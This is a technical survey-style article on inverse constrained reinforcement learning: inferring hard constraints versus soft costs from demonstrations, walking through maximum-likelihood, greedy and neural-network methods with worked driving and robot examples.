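# Inferring hard constraints and soft costs from demonstrations: inverse constrained reinforcement learning

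## What it means for a rule to be hard or soft

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer which states or actions a *demonstrator*, who may be a person or another program, treats as off limits. The methods learn from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the sequence of situations the demonstrator was in and the actions they took while carrying out a task. Engineers mostly want the rules so they can give them to a robot or a self-driving car, and they infer them because nobody has managed to write them down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the gap a careful driver leaves depends on speed, traffic and weather.

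Suppose the recordings show that drivers never enter a certain street. They may treat it as closed no matter what they would gain by using it, or they may think using it isn't worth the fine. The recordings can look the same either way. The difference matters when a machine that has learned the rule plans a trip on which the street would save an hour. If it learned a hard constraint, it will still avoid the street, but if it learned a soft cost, it might decide that the hour is worth the fine.

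### A drive as a decision process

The standard description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models driving on the roads around Pittsburgh this way. Its more than 300,000 states are stretches of road, and its roughly 900,000 actions are the moves a driver can make at intersections. The rewards are negative, because driving takes time and fuel and is stressful, and they stop when the driver reaches the destination.

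A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, such as an 80% chance of turning left at a certain junction. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one drive. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the search, typically by trial and error, for a policy with the highest expected total reward.

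A generic car model usually allows far more than real drivers do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On one road, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the car's engine can produce at most 4 m/s². No recorded trajectory exceeds either limit, so both count as constraints under their definition, which is a set of state-action pairs that never occur. Yet a driver in enough of a hurry could exceed the speed limit but not the engine's maximum acceleration.

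### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A persistent difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

There are less silly cases. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that one can attach any bounded number Φ(s) to each state and change the reward to

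$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where s′ is the next state, without changing the policy at all. In driving terms, the driver gets 5 extra points for whatever they do at a certain junction and pays 5, discounted by one step, for every move that leads into it. The two cancel on any trip that passes through. More recordings from the same roads don't help, because the altered reward predicts the same recordings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found a way out for demonstrators who choose with a certain kind of randomness: observe the same reward at work under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

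Most methods for inferring constraints avoid the difficulty by taking the reward as known. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that this is because it is hard to tell whether a demonstrator is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. If the reward is fixed in advance, any behaviour it doesn't explain can be attributed to the constraint. Scobee and Sastry call this given reward *nominal* and say it can be generic, such as reaching the goal quickly or using little energy, or come from an earlier period. For an experiment on people walking around an obstacle, they first used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty.

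The assumption can lead the method to mistake a preference for a rule. If drivers avoid a street because of its potholes, and the nominal reward counts only travel time, the method will infer that the street is forbidden. A few researchers do not make this assumption. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a procedure that groups unlabelled demonstrations by apparent preference, then learns separate reward weights for each group along with hard constraints shared by all groups.

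### Budgets, and when a budget is a prohibition

To put a rule into the decision process, researchers add a cost function c(s,a) and a budget ε. The result is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the demonstrator solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \varepsilon .$$

In words: choose the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget.

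If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, the expected cost is an average of nonnegative numbers, so it can be zero only if every trajectory with a nonzero probability has zero cost. This is a *hard constraint*, which rules out any step with a positive cost, regardless of the reward.

The argument requires non-negative costs. If some actions had negative costs, a driver could use them to offset the cost of driving down the closed street. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep costs between 0 and 1 and note that the sign is important for their proofs. Liu and colleagues define a hard budget slightly more generally, as one equal to the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) instead drops the sum and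 defines a hard constraint as a cost of at most zero at every time step, so a negative cost at one step can't offset a positive cost at another.

When the budget is above zero, a hard constraint and a limit on the average allow different behavior. Gaurav and colleagues read the instruction "do not use more than 3 units of energy" in two ways. As a hard constraint it applies to every trip, and as a budget it applies to the average. A driver who uses 1 unit on half of their trips and 5 on the other half stays within the budget but breaks the hard constraint every time they use 5. Which reading makes sense depends on the case. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station on its remaining charge, where a low average doesn't help if the battery runs out on the way.

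The limit of 3 in the hard version here is consistent with the zero budget above. If any trip that goes past 3 units has a cost of 1 and the allowed expected cost is zero, the two constraints are the same. Wachi and colleagues get a similar result by tracking the remaining allowance at each step, which turns a limit on the whole trip into a limit on each action.

### Penalties and probabilities

Under a *penalty*, the demonstrator subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation, with no budget limiting the total, and then does whatever scores best. It will therefore break the rule if the gain is large enough. Control engineers often use penalties for convenience. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, a controller that can exceed its limits at a penalty always has some solution to its optimisation problem, whereas strict limits can leave it with none. In convex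 problems (roughly, those without misleading local optima), a large enough penalty produces exactly the same behaviour as the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint can be satisfied. A demonstrator facing a finite penalty may therefore never break the rule, so a record without violations doesn't show that the rule is hard.

One can also rewrite the constrained problem above as an ordinary one with reward r − λc, where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as a penalty per unit of cost. But λ depends on the budget and the available rewards. If violations suddenly earn twice as much reward, a demonstrator with a fixed penalty will violate more often, while one who had already used up a budget will keep violating at the same average rate and λ will rise instead.

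A third kind of rule limits the probability of a violation. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use the example of a robot whose chance of hitting an obstacle at any point in an episode must stay below a stated figure. They point out that this is not equivalent to a budget on expected cost. Suppose one driver enters the closed street on 1 trip in 100 and stays there for 20 time steps, while another enters it on 20 trips in 100 for one step each. Both average 0.2 forbidden steps per trip, so they both meet or both exceed any budget on that average, even though the first driver has a 1 per cent chance of a violation on each trip and the second has a 20 per cent chance.

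Wachi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of limit are connected in one direction, because the probability of at least one forbidden step never exceeds the expected number of such steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.05 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 5 per cent, but it is stricter than necessary. It would exclude the driver with the single long visit, who easily meets the 5 per cent limit. The distinction disappears when a rule must hold with probability 1, since such a rule is a hard constraint, as *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes.

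Papers use the term "soft constraint" inconsistently. Gaurav and colleagues use it to mean a budget, as do Liu and colleagues in their definitions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) uses "soft" for methods that tolerate violations at a bounded penalty. The review recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits in a power grid, and soft ones where the constraint encodes a preference or the system can recover. This is sensible advice for a designer who can choose the kind of constraint, but someone inferring another person's rule has to find out which kind it was.

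Gaurav and colleagues also prefer budgets because, in an environment with any randomness, a demonstrator can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero, even if they want to. If a gust of wind pushes a car over a lane line, a method that allows only hard constraints has to treat crossing that line as permitted.

### How a demonstrator chooses

To get from recordings to rules, one needs a model of how somebody with a given reward and given rules behaves. Real people don't always take the best route, so the model has to leave room for worse ones. Nearly all of this literature uses the *maximum-entropy model* of Ziebart and colleagues. In a world without chance events, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

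$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{R(\xi)/T}$$

if the rules permit the trajectory, and zero if they don't. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all permitted trajectories, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the *temperature*. As it approaches zero the demonstrator becomes a perfect optimiser, and as it grows the choice becomes random. (Scobee and Sastry write β for 1/T, and then absorb it into the reward.) At temperature 1, each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

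The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues chose among the many distributions over routes that would match the recorded drivers' average mileage on each type of road and average number of left turns. They took the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those averages. They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a prediction based on travel time alone. The best rival inverse method came within about a percentage point, so the result is stronger evidence for learning drivers' preferences than for this particular formula.

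Under this model, every permitted route keeps some probability, however poor its reward. A finite penalty makes a route rare, but only a prohibition makes it impossible. The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Kang proves that a step-by-step version of the model can be read in two different ways. In one, which economists favour, the demonstrator always picks the option that best suits their current tastes, which shift from moment to moment and can't be observed. In the other, the demonstrator deliberately randomizes their choices. Both readings give the same probabilities, so recorded choices can't show which is correct. If a driver enters the closed street, the formula alone can't establish whether they did so by mistake or on purpose.

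### Three routes

To compare the methods, suppose drivers choose between a shortcut worth 10, a detour worth 9 and a longer detour worth 8, at temperature 1. This extends an example by Liu and colleagues in which the shortest path is worth 10 and the second-shortest 9. The percentages are illustrative calculations from the formula above, not experimental results.

| Route | Nominal reward | Share of drivers, no rule | Share if the shortcut is off limits |
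|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 67% | 0% |
| Detour | 9 | 24% | 73% |
| Longer detour | 8 | 9% | 27% |

Suppose ten drivers go by and none takes the shortcut. Without any rule, the chance of that is about 1 in 57,000, so something is keeping them off it. A hard constraint would make this result certain. A penalty of 5 would cut the shortcut's share of trips to 1.3 per cent, and all ten drivers would then avoid it 88 per cent of the time. With a budget that lets drivers use the shortcut on one trip in a hundred, all ten would avoid it 90 per cent of the time. The chance is also 88 per cent if there is no rule but the nominal reward is wrong and the shortcut is really worth 5 to these drivers. The ten trips favour the hard constraint over the penalty by a factor of only 1.14.

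## The first maximum-likelihood method, 2018 to 2020

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built an algorithm on the reasoning behind the shortcut example. They assume that the cost of a trajectory (its length, say) is known, and that each demonstration breaks no rule and is the lowest-cost trajectory the rules allow. Then every lower-cost trajectory that the vehicle could physically have followed between the same two points must break a rule.

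The method finds these lower-cost trips by starting from the demonstration, changing it in a random direction by a random amount, keeping the result if it still reaches the goal at a lower cost, and repeating. It also divides the space into cells, each marked 0 for allowed or 1 for forbidden. Every cell on a demonstration must be 0, and every lower-cost trip must pass through at least one cell marked 1. A standard integer programming solver then looks for a marking that satisfies these conditions.

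A lower-cost trip that crosses twenty unfamiliar cells shows only that at least one of them is forbidden. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the demonstration fixed and vary a short stretch. If moving a single point lowers the trip's cost, the point's new position must be forbidden. In one test, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip if the slope reached 0.05, and the algorithm recovered that limit exactly from a single trajectory.

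### Many rules fit

In other cases, several rules fit the demonstrations equally well. Chou and colleagues show this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, where there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, 256 sets are consistent with the cells that the demonstrator visited. Any trip with a lower cost than the demonstrated one must cross a forbidden cell, which cuts the 256 sets to three. These three disagree about two cells, at least one of which must be forbidden. More demonstrations on this grid wouldn't show which, because no choice of start and goal gives a lower-cost trip through only one of the two.

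They also prove more generally that a cell can be identified as forbidden with certainty only if it is at most one time step's travel inside the forbidden region, because one has to know that every other cell on some lower-cost trip is allowed. The middle of a large obstacle therefore can't be identified with certainty. This limit matters mainly because the algorithm doesn't always find the whole edge. For example, when cost is path length, a straight demonstration has no lower-cost alternative, so it gives no information about what lies beside it.

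One can either report only the cells that are forbidden in every consistent marking or add a preference among markings. In several experiments, Chou and colleagues preferred markings in which neighbouring cells have the same status. Scobee and Sastry object that adding a preference leaves open which one to use.

The assumption that demonstrators always choose the lowest-cost permitted trip causes a different problem. Suppose that, of ten drivers, seven take a detour worth 9 and three take a longer detour worth 8. If those three are perfect optimisers, the shorter detour must be closed, yet seven drivers used it. Chou and colleagues' method can allow for demonstrations somewhat worse than the best. For people steering a car in a simulator, they treated any trip with a cost below 90 per cent of the demonstration's as certainly forbidden, and let the probability that a trip was forbidden fall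 linearly to zero at 100 per cent. The error was larger than in any of their other experiments, and the 90 per cent threshold was their own assumption.

### The likelihood of a constraint set

Scobee and Sastry instead asked how probable the recordings would be under each possible rule. They used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model, which allows for drivers who take the longer detour.

Let D be a set of N independent demonstrations and C a set of forbidden states and actions. At temperature 1, the probability of the recordings is

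$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in D}e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}^{C}(\xi),$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if C permits the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(C) is the sum of the exponentiated rewards over all permitted trajectories. If every candidate set is equally plausible beforehand, the set that gives this expression its highest value is also the most probable one given the recordings.

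The rewards and the recordings are fixed, so C can change the probability of the recordings in only two ways. If C forbids anything the demonstrators did, one of the indicators is zero and so is the whole product. Otherwise, C matters only through the sum Z(C), and a smaller Z(C) makes the recordings more probable. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z(C). The largest terms belong to the trajectories with the highest rewards, which are also the most probable under the model if C allows them.

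To put a number on this, let p be the total probability that the model without the new rule gives to the trajectories C would remove. Then Z(C) is 1 − p times the old sum, and if C removes none of the recordings,

$$\frac{P(D\mid C)}{P(D\mid\text{no rule})}=\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^{N}.$$

The most likely constraint set is therefore the one that removes the most expected behaviour without removing any observed behaviour.

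In the three-route example, the model without a rule puts 67 per cent of drivers on the shortcut. By the formula, forbidding the shortcut makes each demonstration that avoids it 2.99 times as likely, and ten of them about 57,000 times as likely. (These and the later figures for the three routes are again illustrative calculations.) If one of the ten drivers uses the shortcut, the likelihood of the ban drops to zero, regardless of the other nine. This happens even though, with no rule, there would be only about a 1 in 2,700 chance that at most one of the ten would take the shortcut.

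The likelihood also ranks the possible constraints, which Chou and colleagues lacked a way to do. Suppose the shortcut crosses a bridge and then follows a lane, and the bridge also leads to another fast route that nobody took. Closing either the bridge or the lane would explain why nobody took the shortcut. Closing the bridge would also explain why nobody took the other route, so it has the higher likelihood. If every possible trip uses either both the bridge and the lane or neither, the two closures rule out the same trips and have equal likelihood.

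### Why the best fit forbids too much

Under this formula, forbidding something that nobody did can never make the recordings less likely. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs can be a candidate, the most likely set is always the one that forbids every pair absent from the recordings. If all ten drivers happen to take the detour, this set also forbids the longer detour and gives the recordings a probability of 1. A car that learned these rules could only repeat what other cars had already done.

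Some restriction is therefore necessary. One could consider only a library of plausible rules, as Scobee and others did in an earlier project by calculating a family of likely unsafe regions. One could also prefer small constraint sets to large ones. Liu and colleagues illustrate this preference with a demonstrator who takes extra steps to get around something in the middle of a grid. A forbidden row in the middle explains the extra steps. Forbidden rows along the top and bottom would also fit the path, but they would have had little effect on it.

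Liu and colleagues write Scobee and Sastry's objective with an explicit penalty for each additional constraint. Scobee and Sastry considered such a penalty but set it aside because it would require comparing every combination of constraints. A grid of 81 cells with eight possible moves has about 90 possible constraints, each forbidding one cell, one kind of move everywhere, or one feature such as a type of ground. These can be combined in more than 10²⁷ ways.

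### Adding one ban at a time

The algorithm adds bans one at a time. It first computes how the demonstrator would behave without any new bans. For each possible ban, it then calculates the share of expected trips that would break it at least once. It discards any ban that a recorded trip breaks and adopts the remaining one that rules out the largest share of expected trips. It then recomputes the expected behaviour with that ban in place and repeats the search.

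Scobee and Sastry needed the probability that a trip visits a cell at least once, but the procedure of Ziebart and colleagues computes the expected number of visits. If half of all trips pass through a cell twice and the rest avoid it, the expected number of visits is one per trip, but forbidding the cell removes only half of the trips. Their version therefore tracks, at each time step, the probability that a trip has already visited the cell, and doesn't count repeat visits. If a ban leaves a state with no permitted action, the algorithm also forbids the moves that are certain to lead there. This can create new dead ends, so it repeats the step until nothing changes.

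Taking the best single ban each time need not produce the best combination. The problem has the same form as choosing a few sets that together cover as much as possible, which is known to be computationally hard. Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, showed that the step-by-step choice always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best choice covers. Scobee and Sastry carry the result over. After i rounds,

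$$P(\text{removed by the greedy set})\ \ge\ \left(1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}\right)P(\text{removed by the best set of } i \text{ bans}).$$

The factor is 1 for a single ban, 0.75 for two and about 0.67 for six.

This bound is a weak guarantee, because the likelihood depends on how much probability the bans leave. A set of bans that removes 99 per cent of the expected trips makes each demonstration 100 times as likely, but a set that removes two-thirds as many makes it only about 3 times as likely. The bound also doesn't show that any of the bans are real, because it compares the greedy set with the best-fitting set, which may contain bans that don't exist.

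### When to stop

Left to run, the procedure would go on forbidding things until only recorded behaviour remained. Scobee and Sastry stop it when the next ban no longer improves the fit by enough. They measure fit with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, usually shortened to KL divergence, which compares how often each trajectory appears in the recordings with how often the model predicts it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_D(\xi)\ln\frac{P_D(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)}.$$

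It is zero when the two match exactly and grows as the model gives too little probability to what people did. They preferred it to the likelihood because the likelihood changes with the number of recordings, even when the proportions stay the same.

If a ban removes trips with total probability p under the current model, the KL divergence falls by −ln(1 − p), which is 1.09 for the shortcut. Scobee and Sastry settled on a threshold of 0.1, so with natural logarithms a ban is accepted if p is more than about 9.5 per cent.

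Forbidding one route can raise the gain from forbidding another above the threshold. Suppose all ten drivers took the detour. At first, forbidding the longer detour would gain 0.094, just short of the threshold. Once the algorithm has forbidden the shortcut, the predicted share of drivers on the longer detour rises from 9 to 27 per cent. Forbidding the longer detour would now gain 0.31, so the algorithm forbids that as well.

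The gain doesn't depend on the number of recordings, so the algorithm can accept a ban based on one trip or reject a ban despite overwhelming evidence. For example, if a route would normally attract 1 per cent of drivers and a thousand drivers all avoid it, closing the route makes the recordings about 23,000 times as likely. But the gain in KL divergence is only 0.01, and the algorithm rejects the ban.

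*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this greedy search. It states the stopping rule as a minimum gain in log-likelihood and calls the two versions equivalent. They would be equivalent if the paper averaged the log-likelihood over the demonstrations, but it defines it as a sum. With the paper's 20 demonstrations, the same threshold would be 20 times easier to pass when applied to the sum.

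### A simulated grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. A simulated demonstrator travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions, and loses reward for the distance it travels. Some cells produce a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true constraints forbid one feature, certain moves and certain cells. Given 100 demonstrations and the 0.1 threshold, the algorithm selected six constraints, starting with a feature, then a move, then cells. All six were among the true constraints.

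The method missed a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right on the bottom row, so almost nobody would have made that move even if it were allowed. The same problem appears if we add a fourth route worth 3 to the example. With the shortcut closed, the model predicts that about 0.2 per cent of drivers will take this route, so the chance that ten drivers all avoid it is only 1.02 times as high with a ban as without one. No choice of threshold would fix this, because the recordings contain almost no evidence about a rule that nobody is tempted to break. The missing rule could still matter later, because a robot that learned the other rules here would use the forbidden move if it then had to reach a goal to its upper left.

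Scobee and Sastry also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten draws for each setting. A larger share of the selected bans was false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence between the model and the demonstrations could be low even when many of the bans were false, so a low divergence is poor evidence that the bans are correct.

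Suppose only the shortcut of the three routes is really closed. With the threshold at 0.1, the algorithm will wrongly close either detour if no recorded driver used it. More recordings make this mistake less likely, even though their number doesn't enter the gain.

| Drivers recorded | Chance of closing a detour that is open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

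With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm would still mark the shortcut as closed but would no longer wrongly mark the longer detour. If the longer detour really were closed, though, the algorithm would never detect this, however many drivers it observed. Someone who doesn't already know the rules has no obvious way to choose between 0.1 and 0.5.

False bans still occur in later work. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* tested its version on a 6-by-6 grid where water was forbidden, using ten trips by a simulated traveller who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. The algorithm correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also forbade several ordinary cells that neither traveller had visited, which the paper attributes to the limited coverage of the data.

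### Sixteen people and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and looked only for forbidden cells, using the reward they had learned from the empty floor.

The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every cell the obstacle covered, but the marked cells made the others unlikely to be visited, so marking those too would have gained little. It also marked three cells where there was no obstacle. A lower threshold would have filled in more of the real obstacle, at the risk of adding more false cells.

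Scobee's doctoral dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), looks more closely at those three cells. The model matched the walkers better with the inferred constraints than with the true ones, because the inferred constraints moved more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was working as intended and that some influence missing from the model may have affected how people walked.

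If so, this is the pothole problem from the previous section, in real data. It also differs from the false bans on the simulated grid, which became rarer with more demonstrations. If people do prefer the left, recording a thousand more of them will only strengthen the apparent evidence that the right-hand side is forbidden.

### What makes the rules hard

This method considers only hard constraints, so every rule it finds is one. The ten trips are 57,000 times as likely if the shortcut is closed as if there is no rule, but only 1.14 times as likely as if the shortcut carries a penalty of 5. The method never makes the second comparison. Other methods, some of them earlier, infer penalties instead of prohibitions.

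Chou and colleagues also chose hard constraints. They argue that a self-driving car must never collide, and that learning a penalty instead makes it unclear whether the demonstrator moved to avoid the penalty or to save cost. The argument about collisions is a good reason to give a car hard constraints, but it isn't evidence that the demonstrator's own rules were hard.

The method also finds only rules that every demonstration obeys. Scobee and Sastry write that their methods "require *all* demonstrations to contain *no* violations of the constraints we will estimate". If one driver cuts across the corner of a gravel patch, the algorithm can no longer forbid gravel. It may still forbid some of the gravel cells that driver missed, but this is a weaker rule and probably not the one the other drivers were following.

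Scobee's dissertation explains that the method treats the demonstrations as if somebody had already discarded any that broke a relevant rule. That is reasonable if the aim is to copy good behaviour, but it can make a soft rule look hard. If drivers treat the shortcut as carrying a penalty of 2, about 21 per cent of them will still use it. If somebody deletes those trips, the rest split 73 to 27 between the detour and the longer detour, as they would if the shortcut were closed, so no analysis of them could tell the two cases apart.

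Scobee and Sastry suggested relaxing the requirement so that the method could learn rules people occasionally break, and several later methods tolerate violations. Scobee notes in the dissertation that such a method would still learn "hard constraints which are satisfied probabilistically by demonstrators". A driver who used the shortcut would count as having failed to follow an absolute rule, even if they had considered the fine and decided to pay it.

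## Neural networks, chance and unknown dynamics, 2020 to 2026

Scobee and Sastry's search scores every candidate ban separately and requires knowing in advance where each action leads. That is feasible on a grid of 81 cells, but not for a simulated four-legged robot whose state is described by 113 continuous variables. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) kept the same likelihood but replaced the list of bans with a neural network.

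The network is a *feasibility function* ζ(s,a), which gives each state and action a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The feasibility of a whole trajectory is the product over its steps:

$$\zeta(\xi)=\prod_t \zeta(s_t,a_t).$$

If one step has a feasibility near 0, the product of all the steps' feasibilities is also near 0, so a trajectory counts as allowed only if every step does. Small shortfalls also compound, so if each of 500 steps has a feasibility of 0.99, the product is below 0.01.

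The product takes the place of the 0-or-1 indicator in the earlier likelihood. Since the network's output changes smoothly with its parameters θ, one can now improve the fit in small steps along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\xi_i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\xi)\big].$$

The first term raises the feasibility of what the N demonstrators did. The second lowers the feasibility of what the *learner* does, where the learner is a policy π trained on the nominal reward and the current feasibility function. The terms cancel where the learner and the demonstrators go equally often, and feasibility falls where the learner goes more often.

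With few recordings, the network would learn to give low values to anything the demonstrators happened not to do. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract δ·|1 − ζ(ξ)| from the objective for each recorded or learner trajectory, which pulls the outputs towards 1. The constant δ works much like Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold, and someone also has to choose its value.

Training alternates between the learner and the network. The algorithm first trains the learner to earn as much reward as it can under the current feasibility function. It then samples the learner's trajectories, updates the network and trains the learner again. Because training the learner is slow, the algorithm uses each batch of trajectories for several network updates. It reweights every step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one, and stops updating on that batch when the old and new policies differ too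 much.

### Robots and a wall

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden rule forbade them to go more than 3 units behind the start. In a third test, an agent was supposed to do laps of a track and collect a reward at certain tiles. Without a rule, it earned more reward by moving back and forth over one tile than by doing laps.

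In all three tests, the learner reached about the same reward as the demonstrator. So did a competing method adapted from imitation learning, which trains a network to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's current attempts and adds the logarithm of the network's output to the reward. A simpler classifier, trained once to separate demonstrations from unconstrained behaviour, did much worse.

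The rival methods did worse when Anwar and colleagues transferred the learned rule to other robots. They used the feasibility function learned on the Ant to train an Ant with two disabled legs and a point-shaped robot that earns reward by circling. Only the function from their own method let the new robots match an expert's reward. With the other two functions, the robots never broke the rule but earned less than robots trained without any rule, probably because the functions prohibited too much.

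These results are good evidence that the network can learn where a rule applies, but they don't show whether it can learn how strict the rule is. The true rule was always hard, and a robot that stays on the permitted side of the wall gets the same score whether the network's output for the other side is 0 or 0.3.

### What an output of 0.3 means

In the likelihood, an output of 0.3 multiplies a trajectory's weight by 0.3, which is the same as subtracting about 1.2 from its reward, because −ln 0.3 is about 1.2. In the three-route example, 37 per cent of drivers would still take a shortcut with a feasibility of 0.3. (The figures for routes and drivers in this section are again illustrative calculations.) Taken literally, the network therefore describes demonstrators who face a penalty. To describe a ban, it would have to output exactly zero, which it can approach but never reach.

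Anwar and colleagues intend the outputs as hard constraints, but they can't train the learner with a budget of zero. The outputs never quite reach 1, so no policy could satisfy it. They instead limit the average of 1 − ζ(ξ) to "a very small value". If that limit were 0.01, the learner could take a shortcut with a feasibility of 0.3 on at most 1.4 per cent of trips. A feasibility of 0.3 therefore nearly rules out the shortcut in training, although it is only a mild penalty in the likelihood.

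An output of 0.3 can also have more than one cause. If 37 per cent of the recorded drivers use the shortcut, training settles at 0.3, which suggests a mild rule. If none of them use it, 0.3 may just mean that training stopped early. In a one-parameter version of the network that starts at 0.5 and takes gradient steps of size 1, the shortcut's feasibility is 0.31 after three steps and about 0.006 after a hundred.

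It may also be unclear where a hard rule applies. Suppose every trip over the shortcut uses both a bridge and a lane, and only one of them is closed. Each update lowers the feasibility values of the bridge and the lane equally, so both are 0.3 when their product, the trip's feasibility, has fallen to 0.09. These values reflect uncertainty about which one is closed, not a mild rule against using either. Bayesian methods handle this case better by giving each candidate rule its own probability.

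Training the network for longer would reveal whether an output value came from stopping early, and the recordings would show whether any driver used the shortcut. But an output near 0 doesn't show that a rule is hard, because the output also moves towards 0 when a finite penalty is enough to keep every recorded driver off the shortcut.

### When bad luck looks like a choice

The discussion so far has assumed that every action has a predictable result, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their formula holds only in that case. When outcomes are random, a demonstrator can end up in a forbidden state by bad luck, like the driver blown over a lane line. Under Scobee and Sastry's formula, one such accident rules out any constraint forbidding that state.

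Chance also distorts predictions of what people would do without a rule. Suppose a driver can take the detour, worth 9, or a mountain pass worth 10 if clear and 0 if blocked, with even odds. One way to extend the trajectory formula is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its chance events. The pass then has a weight of ½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰, which is more than the detour's e⁹, so the model predicts that 58 per cent of drivers will take it. That is too many, since the pass is worth only 5 on average. The formula treats a clear road as something the driver can choose. When nobody takes the pass, a method based on this formula will infer that it is forbidden.

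The *maximum causal entropy* model avoids this mistake. It works backwards from the end of the task, using

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Q is the value of an action, averaged over the states it may lead to, and V is the value of a state. Only 1.8 per cent of drivers now take the pass, so its absence from the recordings is unsurprising. Gleave and Toyer explain the term "causal entropy" in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The randomness of a trajectory comes partly from the world and partly from the agent's choices. Causal entropy measures only the randomness of the choices, each conditioned on what the agent could have known at the time.

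### An allowed risk

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, combined this model with a rule about risk. A demonstrator may take an action only if its chance of leading straight into a dangerous state x is at most ψ(x):

$$P(s_{t+1}=x\mid s_t,a_t)\le\psi(x).$$

A limit of 0 forbids any action that might lead to x, and a limit of 1 forbids nothing. The rule applies to the risk a driver accepts, so a driver who takes a permitted action and is then blown across the line hasn't broken it.

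The search is still greedy. A new rule removes actions and so lowers V at the start of the task from V₀ to V₁, which makes each demonstration e^(V₀−V₁) times as likely. (For closing the shortcut, V₀−V₁ is the 1.09 found earlier.) A lower limit ψ(x) removes more actions, so the best fit is always the lowest limit that still permits everything the demonstrators did, which equals the highest risk of entering x that any of them took. McPherson and colleagues set the limit higher only when this value would leave a nearby state with no permitted action.

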